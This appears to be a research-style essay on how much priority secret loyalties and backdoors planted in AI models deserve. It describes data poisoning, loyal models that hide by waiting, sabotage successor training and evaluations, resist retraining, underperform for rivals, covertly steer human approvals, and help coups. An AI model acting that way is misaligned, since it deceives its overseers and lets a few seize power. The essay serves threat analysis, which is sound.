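# How much priority planted hidden objectives deserve among AI safety efforts

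## What a planted hidden objective is, and what giving it priority means

A planted hidden objective is a goal or behaviour that someone deliberately put into an AI model and concealed from its developer, auditors or users. Spies and criminals have long slipped secret functions into other people's software. This old worry in computer security has spread to AI safety because governments and companies now give AI models work that used to need trusted staff. Researchers disagree about how much effort the danger deserves, partly because they define it differently.

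In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a case in late 2028. AI agents write roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies rely on the same coding model. Chinese intelligence has tampered with that model's training. The model writes good code nearly everywhere, but when the context suggests American software, it sometimes inserts a subtle flaw, no more often than ordinary AI-written code would contain one. Chinese intelligence then uses the flaws to get into payment systems and military networks. The company that makes the model finds out after nine months. By then nobody can tell the sound code from the sabotaged code, so government and industry start rewriting years of software.

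The story is invented, but the dependence on AI that it assumes is already developing. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported in July 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the internal code at Anthropic, the AI company that makes it.

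### How a model comes to have a goal

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote line by line. A language model is instead a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which its developer produces through training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads trillions of words and word fragments, many of them from the public internet, and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it is not yet an assistant. To make it one, the developer does post-training, which starts by showing the model a much smaller set of good answers. The model then produces its own answers, people and software score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring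 ones more likely.

A model's tendencies come from the many small adjustments made during training, not from a goal that someone types in. Whoever influences the training examples or the scores therefore influences the tendencies. Suppose that thousands of examples compare software suppliers, and the same supplier comes out slightly ahead in most of them. The model may learn to favour that supplier, even though no example contains an instruction to do so, because the preference helps it predict the examples.

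Training data can also give a model a trait that has no visible connection to the data. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which a model with a fondness for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model built on the same base became fond of owls after training on them. A person reading those numbers would have found nothing about owls. The main difference between tampering with a model and tampering with a program is that security tools can flag an altered line of code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour.

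### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

The coding model could go wrong in several ways, and the differences matter later.

It could have an ideological bias, meaning a general slant, say towards the Chinese Communist Party, in whatever it writes about politics. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as the least worrying kind, because evaluators can find a consistent slant just by asking many political questions. (Plenty of bias also drifts in with the training text. It counts as a planted hidden objective only where somebody put it there and kept quiet.)

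The model could have a backdoor, which is a fixed harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, such as a phrase or some feature of the context. Without the signal, the model behaves like a clean one, so a test that doesn't include the signal won't detect the backdoor.

A model could also have a secret loyalty, a planted hidden objective to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, usually called the principal. Kwon distinguishes a loyalty from a backdoor by who decides on the harmful act. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses both the signal and the response in advance, whereas one who plants a loyalty chooses only whom the model serves. The model then has to work out what the principal wants, whether the present task offers an opportunity to act, how likely somebody is to notice, and what to do. That takes a fairly capable model.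 Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their day were not yet capable enough, and expected that to change soon.

In May 2026 Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, replaced this sharp division with two sliding scales. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary from the research organisation Forethought, gives the ends of each. Activation breadth runs from one narrow trigger of the attacker's choosing to a model that continuously judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action breadth runs from a single act, fixed in advance, to whatever the model thinks will serve the principal. Kwon and colleagues devised the scales for loyalties, but bias fits on them well enough:

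| What the coding model does | Activation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves one set kind of flaw when it meets a signal (backdoor) | Narrow | Narrow |
| Shades everything it writes on politics in one direction (ideological bias) | Wide | Narrow |
| Works normally until it meets a password, then serves its principal as it thinks best (secret loyalty with a password) | Narrow | Wide |
| Looks for openings to serve its principal in every task (secret loyalty without a password) | Wide | Wide |

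The imagined model of 2028 falls somewhere between narrow and wide. It activates across all American software, which is a broad range, and it needs some judgement to pick a flaw that reviewers will miss. So far researchers have mostly built narrow examples, while the argument that a loyalty could help someone seize power relies on wide ones.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, adds a variant that doesn't fit the scales well, in which a password switches off the model's safeguards and makes it obey whatever instructions follow. This is still a planted hidden objective, but it isn't a loyalty, because the model has no principal and obeys anyone who knows the password.

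### Hard cases

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended. If that is right, the case belongs with accidental misalignment, in which training gives a model goals that are contrary to the developer's intention and that nobody planted.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (a schemer is an AI that conceals its goals in order to pursue them) separates the question of whether somebody inserted a motivation from the question of whether it is a loyalty. A loyalty can arise by accident, for instance because a model knows who made it and "serve my maker" is a simple goal to learn. An objective can also be planted without being a loyalty, as when an extremist poisons training data to spread an ideology and no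 principal benefits. The article also distinguishes loyalty from shared values. An AI that values animal welfare for its own sake may be useful to a principal who cares about it too, but that doesn't make the AI loyal to him, because a loyal AI would keep following his interests if they changed.

An accidental loyalty can look just like a planted one. An auditor who finds that a model favours its maker's chief executive has not shown that the chief executive planted the loyalty. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be easier to pass off as accidents. According to the article, accidental loyalties are less dangerous because no power-seeking conspirator is behind them. A chief executive who discovers one may well report it.

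Open loyalty is easier to classify. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that protect whoever commissions a task, for example by withholding information that an opponent could exploit. These agents have no planted hidden objective, because they are open about whom they serve, and the paper assumes a legitimate principal. Open loyalty may still be dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) list an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders as a separate risk from secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues set open loyalty aside because governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that is stated in a published specification of the model's behaviour. Those checks cannot address a loyalty that nobody knows about.

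Published definitions differ on whether a hidden rule counts when the developer itself ordered it. Banerjee and Aarne want models free of "secret or unauthorized" modifications, so a change that management approved and then hid still counts. Such a change also counts under the definition from Kwon and colleagues, which depends on whether operators, auditors and users know of the loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a loyalty concealed from other legitimate actors "including the AI developer", which, read literally, excludes a company-wide conspiracy. That can hardly be the intention, since the same essay names the leadership of AI companies among those most likely to plant such a loyalty. The sensible reading is that a chief executive who hides a rule from the rest of the company is hiding it from the developer.

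The wide definition includes some innocent cases. For example, a company conceals a behaviour from its users if it trains its model to refuse certain questions about weapons and doesn't publish the list. People in this debate worry instead about concealed rules that serve somebody at the expense of the people relying on the model, and "secret loyalty" is the better term for those.

### What it means to give the danger priority

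To call a danger a priority can mean simply that it is very bad. It can also mean that the next researcher, or the next million dollars, should go there and not somewhere else. That second claim concerns marginal priority: how much good one more unit of effort does here compared with the same unit spent elsewhere. A rough formula for the good that an extra unit does is

marginal priority = (p × H × s) / E

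where p is the probability that the harm happens if nobody adds to the effort already under way, H is the size of the harm, s is the share of the expected harm that a doubling of effort would remove, and E is the effort already going in. The division by E is there because doubling a field of ten people takes ten more, while doubling a field of a thousand takes a thousand.

Made-up numbers show how far this can depart from a ranking by badness. Suppose two dangers each have a harm of 100 on a common scale. The first has a probability of 10%, 500 people work on it, and doubling their number would remove 2% of the expected harm. Each added person then removes 0.10 × 100 × 0.02 / 500 = 0.0004 units of expected harm. The second has a probability of 1%, 20 people work on it, and doubling their number would remove 10%. Each added person then removes 0.01 × 100 × 0.10 / 20 = 0.005 units, about twelve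 times as much, even though the second danger is a tenth as likely.

A grave danger can therefore deserve little extra effort because enough people already work on it, or because the extra people available couldn't reduce it. Davidson's note gives an example of the second case. He considers three levels of security at AI companies. At the best level, a company keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data, stops anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and audits its finished models. At the middle level, it does all of this except keep the records. At the worst level, it only audits. The risk is highest at the worst level, where an attacker could replace the real model with a disloyal one. Yet he would give research on that situation about 5% of additional machine-learning effort, against 55% for the middle level and 40% for the best, because preventing a swap takes ordinary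 security work, not better machine-learning techniques.

The formula is only as good as its inputs, and E is more slippery than it looks. Should it include only the people who work on secret loyalties by name, or everyone who studies how to find hidden goals in AI models? The first count is tiny and the second is not, and the quotient swings accordingly. (A matching adjustment to s helps: if other people's auditing research already covers most of the problem, the specialists' own work removes less of it.)

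### The premises

*Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, from an organisation that builds and tests secretly loyal models for study, gives three reasons to prioritise the problem: a small group could use such loyalties to seize power, there is concrete work to do, and very few people are doing it. The full argument needs six premises, and each has doubters.

1. The harm is grave. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ* gives a reason to rank it below an AI takeover (a lasting seizure of power by AI systems with goals of their own): an AI that serves a living person cannot very well kill everyone.
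2. Someone would try. Banerjee and Aarne doubt it of criminals out for money, who do better from ransomware and theft.
3. It can be done. Kwon suspects that a loyalty robust enough to guide a model in new situations takes far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor does.
4. Defence is affordable. Davidson expects audits to fall short in the end at companies that don't also record everything they train on.
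5. Security will not cover it anyway. The same Forethought note calls it more likely than not that companies will keep such records by the time the danger turns catastrophic.
6. Few people work on it. Anyone who counts all research on hidden goals can reply, in the words that the article on schemer motivations gives to an imagined sceptic, "That's what we've been working on for a decade!"

In the formula, H is the severity of the harm and E is the number of people working on the problem. The term s reflects the affordability of defence, and p reflects the other three premises. Because the terms multiply, the case fails if p, H or s is very low, however strong the rest is.

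The premise about affordable defence is also in tension with the one about security. The cheaper protection is, the more likely companies are to install it without prompting from researchers. So the case for priority holds only if a modest number of extra people could bring about protection and there is some reason it won't happen without them. Companies may be in too much of a hurry, for example, or the safeguards may be meant to stop some of the executives who would have to approve them.

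## The argument that secret loyalties could decide who holds power

People who want more work on secret loyalties worry most that a secretly loyal AI could help a few people take over a country. Davidson and colleagues made this argument in an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which they define as illegitimate seizures of power by a small group using advanced AI. They were considering AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. No such AI existed at the time, but many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

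### From a company's models to an army's

Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers must be willing to shoot, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and each of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues think coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be too. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other units from stepping in, but even those coups needed a thousand or more people to cooperate.

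Advanced AI could do the same work without anybody's consent. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, if an AI system needed no more computation than a human brain, a company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, but even a thousandth of the upper figure would be ten million AI workers, more than the American federal government employs.

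The simplest approach is to use such a workforce openly. A head of state could insist that the army's robots obey the commander-in-chief, and would then no longer need human soldiers. Public scrutiny might prevent this, but a secret loyalty would escape that scrutiny.

When Davidson and colleagues wrote, secretly planting a loyalty in a leading model would have been very difficult, partly because it took so much technical work. They expect automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, to remove that obstacle. A chief executive could order obedient AI systems to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to the one after it, with no human in a position to object.

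Developers often start a new generation from fresh weights, which hold nothing of the old model, so the old model would have to pass a secret loyalty on through its work on the new one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents that help train a successor could distort the data or the scores it learns from, and could sabotage the tests that would reveal the damage. The paper deals mostly with accidental misalignment, but a loyalty could be passed on by the same route.

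In his May 2026 essay on how much to worry about secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee points out that a loyalty must also survive any honest training that follows. A loyalty planted in month nine of a year-long training run has to last through months ten to twelve. The attacker therefore needs a model that resists having its goals changed, perhaps by behaving well whenever it suspects that someone is trying to remove them. This resistance is another hidden behaviour for auditors to find.

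A loyalty is also less likely to survive a longer chain of model generations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 90% chance of getting through each change of generation intact and unnoticed. Its chance of surviving six changes is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 70% per change, it is about 12%. But the odds needn't stay constant. If the company's models improve faster than outside auditors' tools, each handover is safer for the conspirator than the one before, and the best chance to catch him would be in the early generations.

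Finally, the loyal systems have to reach institutions with force or authority. Armies will vet what they buy, but Davidson and colleagues fear that the vetting will come too late. By then the developer's internal models may have been loyal to someone for years, and may try hard to pass the army's tests. If one company is far ahead, it may be both the main supplier and the only organisation with the expertise to check its own products.

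They illustrate the sequence with a story set in 2030. The US government merges the leading AI efforts into one project under a Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Reeves has them build loyalty to him into every later system, and no outside organisation has the skill to find it. The army buys drones and tanks with this loyalty built in. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the robots to surround the White House.

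The scenario requires a single project with a long lead, a director whom nobody supervises, and an army that has automated much of its fighting. The last condition is the furthest from present reality, and Reeves couldn't bring it about alone. Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition will push armies to automate, that a crisis could speed this up, and that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army. A secretly loyal AI could also wait, and Banerjee expects that its best strategy would usually be to behave well for a long time and act only once it had real leverage.

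### Three conditions for catastrophe

Banerjee argued that a secret loyalty is dangerous only when three conditions hold at once: the model has acquired the loyalty its principal intended, the loyalty stays hidden, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to do serious damage.

A loyalty can take hold only if the model understands what the principal wants. Banerjee thinks that models already understand this well enough, or soon will. Training can also teach something broader than intended. In one experiment, researchers trained models on examples of insecure computer code, and the models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Similarly, an attacker who wanted a model to favour Kim Jong Un's position on Korean questions might get one that praises dictators everywhere, which would expose the attacker. Banerjee found little evidence that this will stop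 attackers. In the two relevant experiments he cites, the planted loyalties did not spread beyond what was intended. At the end of 2026, it is fair to call this condition met for narrow loyalties, but the evidence is much thinner for the wide ones that a coup would need.

Banerjee is least sure about the concealment condition. A human spy can keep his plans in his head, but developers can read much of a model's written reasoning. They can also design its working environment so that it can't keep private notes or talk to other AIs unobserved. Banerjee still expects monitoring to get harder as models get smarter.

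Developers collect the transcripts, but people read almost none of them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, of which people review roughly one in every one or two million. Oversight of the rest depends on AI monitors, which may share the blind spots of the models they monitor.

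Those monitors can be quick. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, one flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though stopping the run took another two and a half hours. But a loyal model that is waiting to act gives a monitor nothing to flag. Testing it before release may not help much either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish ordinary production models from one that Anthropic researchers had trained to be misaligned. At the end of 2026, concealment therefore looks feasible for a model that can wait, but much less feasible for one that has to do something conspicuous every week.

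Banerjee suspects that an AI would be capable enough if it could automate AI research, persuade people at a superhuman level, or meaningfully control robots or other physical systems. He calls superhuman persuasion speculative and thinks control of physical systems may take a long time. He expects automated AI research first, because every leading AI company is racing towards it.

### How much AI research AI already does

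Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. They find that companies have handed the first of these to AI fastest. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

Anthropic also estimates how independently Claude works, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected its course and approved the results. Anthropic found that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

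OpenAI described a similar stage in September, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Its target for an actual AI researcher is March 2028.

These figures fall short of Banerjee's threshold, which is an AI that can train its successor on its own. People still choose research directions and decide whether to start a big training run or release a model. But a loyalty may be able to spread without full autonomy. AI agents already generate and filter training data and supply some of the scores that shape new models, so an old model could influence a new one. Human approval may be a weak barrier. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned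 to favour.

How soon the remaining human jobs disappear depends partly on how fast research is speeding up. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused this. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors).

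There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these numbers:

- Outsiders can't check them properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.
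- The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure. Choosing a good research question is not one of those.
- Employees who used the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, yet measured progress only doubled. Either they overestimate the help they get, or their own working speed was never the main thing holding progress back.
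- The acceleration is much harder to see in public. As the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes, someone who looked only at released models could argue for one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Unreleased models undo that argument, and outsiders cannot test those.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged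 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

For secret loyalties, whether people remain involved in research matters more than whether its speed doubles. A company could go twice as fast with a human checking every important step, but that arrangement is unlikely to last because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human to respond, and each further automated step makes the remaining human steps look slower. Pistillo and colleagues find that leading companies expect AI to run the whole research process between 2027 and 2028. Banerjee's capability condition is therefore unmet at the end of 2026, but it could be met within about two years if the companies' own forecasts are right.

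### What would remain if nobody could plant a loyalty

Even if a perfect safeguard made it impossible to plant a loyalty in any model, people could still use AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors: secret loyalties, AI workforces that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, and exclusive access to AI with dangerous abilities. From these they derive four ways of using military AI in a coup, alongside more conventional ones.

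| Route to power | Who could use it | Needs a planted loyalty? |
|---|---|---|
| The army's AI systems openly obey one leader | Head of state or senior officer | No |
| The army's AI systems secretly serve someone outside the chain of command | AI company executive, for example | Yes |
| Someone hacks the army's AI systems | Small group with by far the best hacking AI | No |
| Someone builds a private force fast and in secret | Head of state, or executive of a dominant AI company | No |
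| A conventional coup, or a leader who gradually removes the checks on his power | Head of state or officers | No, though a secretly loyal adviser would help |

The routes aren't equally likely, so one row in five doesn't mean a fifth of the risk. It is more useful to ask who is trying to take power. Davidson and colleagues see the greatest danger in heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Presidents and generals already have formal authority over armed forces, so they can push for openly loyal machines and may never need secretly loyal ones. An AI company's chief executive has no such authority, and without a planted loyalty would have to hack the army's systems or build a separate army. A foreign government is in an even weaker position, since it has no legitimate claim on another country's army. A perfect safeguard against planted loyalties would therefore do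 a good deal to stop a foreign intelligence service but little to stop a president.

Some people who lose one route will take another. Let f be the share of the total risk that runs through planted loyalties, and r the chance that someone who would have succeeded with a loyalty succeeds by other means instead. The safeguard then removes

f × (1 − r)

of the total risk. With f at 20% and r at 60%, it removes 8% and leaves 92%. With f at 50% and r at 20%, it removes 40% and leaves 60%. Both pairs of numbers are made up, and the real ones are anybody's guess, but to remove most of the risk the safeguard would need f above 50% and very little switching.

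How much switching to expect depends on what kind of person might seize power. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many are opportunists, who would act if they had an easy chance but wouldn't try otherwise. Removing that chance stops opportunists permanently, so r is low for them. A determined plotter with other resources will look for another way to take power.

The main reply in defense of the secret-loyalties argument is that the risk factors increase one another. Exclusive access makes planting a loyalty easier, because an executive whose private models are better at AI research than anyone else's could have them plant one that no outside auditor has the tools to find. A secret loyalty could also create exclusive access, if the model performed at full strength for its principal and deliberately underperformed for everyone else. The model could also give its principal's opponents bad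 advice. On this view, many of the futures that look like cases of exclusive access or open loyalty would also involve secret loyalties, so f is larger than the table suggests.

Some exclusive access to advanced models already exists. 80,000 Hours notes that METR's evidence included three internal Anthropic models that are better than any the public has seen. A lead of a few months is weaker than the monopoly Reeves had, but it would be a greater advantage if research sped up.

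The reply is right about f, but it is an awkward argument for prioritizing secret loyalties. If exclusive access makes planting possible, then sharing the strongest models with auditors, legislatures and several competing suppliers would make planting harder, along with hacking and raising private armies. A safeguard against planting would remove only the risks that depend on planting. The case for working on loyalties directly is stronger where exclusive access isn't the cause, as when a foreign intelligence service tampers with a model that many companies can match, or where sharing the strongest models would be too dangerous.

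In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the coups report with Davidson and Finnveden, described how power could concentrate without a coup or hidden objectives planted in AI. In her scenario, AI takes over paid work, and most people lose the leverage of being able to withhold their labour. Governments that live off revenue from the AI sector have less reason to care what voters want, much like some oil-funded governments today. Events move so fast that people need AI to follow them, and whoever runs those systems shapes what people believe. Elections continue, with candidates who suit the big technology companies and offer generous handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

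If a large part of the risk looks like this, planted loyalties account for a smaller share of it. Hadshar considers audits for secret loyalties helpful but narrow. She also worries that they could backfire by moving power from one would-be ruler to another. For example, stopping a chief executive from planting a loyalty might benefit a president with an openly loyal army. She prefers measures that would help in many scenarios, such as AI fact-checking tools for the public and access to the best models for legislatures, courts and journalists.

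Still, she doesn't think only impersonal forces matter. When Qureshi pressed her, she agreed that a world in which powerful people deliberately try to take control is more worrying than one in which power merely drifts, and added that we will probably get the former. The line between the two is blurry. A news filter that its owner has secretly trained to favour him carries a planted hidden objective, even if he never attempts a coup. An audit might expose that objective, but it would find nothing hidden if he favoured himself in his published policy and people kept using the filter because they couldn't follow events without one.

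## Whether a seizure of power by people is as bad as one by AI

A lasting seizure of power probably leaves a person in charge if it results from a planted loyalty, but an AI system with its own goals if it results from accidental misalignment. The size of the harm, H in the formula for marginal priority, therefore depends on how bad each outcome is. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is ten times as bad, planted loyalties come first only if they have a tenfold advantage elsewhere in the formula.

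A planted loyalty could also lead to a seizure of power by AI. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson lists a misaligned AI system among the possible attackers, and such a system would plant a loyalty for its own ends. A human attacker could also lose control of the model. He has to give it one specific goal and be confident that it worked, which is a version of the alignment problem. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, he might hand power to apparently loyal AIs that turn out to have other goals, in which case both he and the people trying to stop him lose.

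### Why a human ruler might be worse

Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than one by humans. He described his note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, as rough.

He first compares the average person with the average AI. People fall well short of their own moral standards, whereas the models he knew were patient, honest and kind. He attributes the difference to what each has learned from. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still rewards its subtler forms. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, supply a great deal of that reward, and can watch a model's actions and even its reasoning more closely than any parent or employer can watch a person.

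In January, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* claimed that developers only ever reward AIs for being nice. A reader objected that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, until it had a chance to take over, so nobody could infer its goals from its good behaviour. In May, Davidson changed "being nice" to "appearing nice", which is a real concession. Another commenter asked whether anyone had evidence that Claude would turn nasty if it were fooled into thinking it ruled the world. Nobody produced any, but the sceptic he was questioning had been worried about much more capable successors.

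In any case, averages are the wrong comparison, as Davidson himself stresses. The AI that matters is one that would actually seize power, and likewise the person. We know roughly how much human values vary, while those of future AI systems could turn out to be almost anything, and that wider spread can reverse the ranking. Suppose that we score values from bad to good, that people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that AIs average 70 with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a bell curve and only those below 30 seize power, the people who do so average about 26 and the AIs about 16. The AIs are better on average and worse once in power. (The numbers are invented, but Davidson draws the same picture as a graph.)

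He then gives two reasons to discount this. First, he argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent values. Second, he doubts that an AI's values would be truly alien, because he expects people and AI systems to form similar concepts of the world.

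The people who seize power are also a selected group, and Davidson thinks the selection could be severe. He expects someone who takes over a country to be high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Such a person might be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be cruel for its own sake. Davidson also worries that a human ruler could be incompetent and, for example, blunder in a contest of threats with another power where a very capable AI would not. A ruler who took AI advice could avoid this too.

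Not everyone who might plausibly seize power fits the description. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the chief executive expects a panicking government to nationalise his company or misuse AI. He wants the best for humankind but also likes being in control, and he starts to wonder whether he could make his company's AIs secretly loyal to him. Davidson allows that even a selfish ruler might behave better once his power was secure and goods were abundant, since he would gain less by mistreating people.

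### Why an AI might still be worse

The main argument that a seizure of power by AI would be worse is that it is more likely to end in human extinction. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and a ruler's interests involve other people, such as his family, his followers and an audience. An AI with unintended goals may have no use for people. A secretly loyal AI should also share some of its principal's scruples, because serving him includes not doing things he would condemn.

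One commenter replied that no human has ever held absolute power, so we can't know how such a person would use it. Hitler needed other people's cooperation. The commenter thought that with machines to replace those people, Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity and left the survivors powerless, which would be ethically little different from extinction. The person he was arguing with disagreed, because survivors could still change things.

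Several readers also thought a human takeover would be easier to recover from, because a dictator can die, change his mind or come to care about somebody. The obvious reply is that he would ask his AIs how to stay in power, and they might be able to keep him alive indefinitely. A very capable AI could remove many of the things that have ended past dictatorships, but a human ruler would almost certainly still be at least as likely to value people as an AI with arbitrary goals.

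Another objection came from a commenter, evhub, who thought Davidson's view correct only if alignment is easy and expected training that rewards outcomes to make alignment harder. Davidson partly agrees. He expects a growing share of training to consist of automated tasks with automatic scores, which would reward drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything unnecessary to the task. An AI with mostly those drives might fill the future with activity of no value to anyone. He still expects such an AI to keep some of the kindness that developers trained into it.

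Some readers of his note came away more convinced that human takeover would be less bad than AI takeover. On balance their case is stronger, because extinction is permanent and because an AI's good behavior in training is weak evidence of how it would act without constraints. But "less bad" could mean half as bad or a hundredth as bad, and the possibility of a cruel ruler makes the low figures hard to defend. If there is a 1% chance of a ruler whose reign is ten times as bad as extinction, that adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the expected badness of human takeover, on a scale where extinction is 1. Anyone who thinks that no amount of suffering could be worse than extinction will reject this calculation.

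### If human takeover were only a tenth as bad

When Davidson announced the coups report, he claimed that work on AI-enabled coups would be well worth doing even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people do it. In the formula, an H ten times smaller is offset by an E ten times smaller if the other terms are equal.

A commenter objected that a human takeover could prevent an AI takeover. Much of the danger of AI takeover comes from companies and countries racing to build more powerful systems, and a person who seized control might end the race and so remove most of that danger. If that person's rule were a tenth as bad as an AI's, the coup could be the best available outcome, and preventing it would do harm.

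Simple arithmetic shows when this is right. Count AI takeover as a loss of 1, human takeover as a loss of 0.1 and a future with neither as no loss. The usual ground for counting AI takeover as a total loss is the argument, set out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is existential risk), that the outcomes such systems want would be about as bad as an empty universe. Now move one percentage point of probability into human takeover. Some of that point comes from futures in which AI would otherwise have taken over, and the rest from futures in which nobody would have. If w is the share from AI-takeover futures, the expected loss changes by

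0.01 × (0.1 − w)

At w = 10%, the change is zero. The extra coups make the world worse below that value and better above it. The break-even share always equals the badness assigned to human takeover, as the table shows for three values. Positive numbers mean more expected loss.

| Share drawn from AI-takeover futures | Human takeover 0.1 as bad | 0.5 as bad | 1.2 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.001 | +0.005 | +0.012 |
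| 10% | 0 | +0.004 | +0.011 |
| 30% | −0.002 | +0.002 | +0.009 |
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.001 | +0.006 |

In the last column the objection fails at every share, so it has no force against Davidson's own leaning. It applies to his fallback.

The commenter assumed that coups would displace the other futures in proportion to how likely those futures were. On that assumption, w is roughly the probability of AI takeover, and anyone who puts that probability above 10% should welcome a coup. Many people who have thought hard about AI risk put it above 10%.

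### Which futures a coup displaces

Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research who co-wrote the coups report, called this a good point but rejected the assumption of proportionality. A leader who seizes power with AI has to trust it to act for him, and he can't easily use people to keep it in check, because most of them oppose the coup. A misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. So if the AI hands power over to the leader, alignment was probably going well, and AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup. Successful coups would then mostly displace futures in which nobody took over.

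Suppose that alignment has failed in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, that AI eventually takes over in all of those worlds and no others unless a coup succeeds first, and that somebody attempts a coup in all 1,000. Where alignment worked, the AI hands power to the coup leader 90% of the time, so 630 coups succeed. Where it failed, the AI does so 10% of the time, so 30 succeed. Only 30 of the 660 successful coups, about 4.5%, happened in worlds headed for AI takeover. That is below the 10% line, so preventing coups is good again. If misaligned AIs handed over power more than about 23% of the time, the share would rise above 10%.

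One participant in the exchange raised three doubts:

- The race between countries might continue after a coup in one of them. Finnveden answered that AI good enough for a coup would soon let a country with a big lead end that race too, but he conceded that this fails if the race is close.
- A misaligned AI might hand power to a leader because a human front is useful, and discard him later. Finnveden granted that this was possible, and said it was then partly a matter of definition whether people or AI had taken over.
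- A country that allows a coup has neglected cheap precautions such as good security and audits, some of which would also have protected it against AI takeover. It has probably neglected alignment as well.

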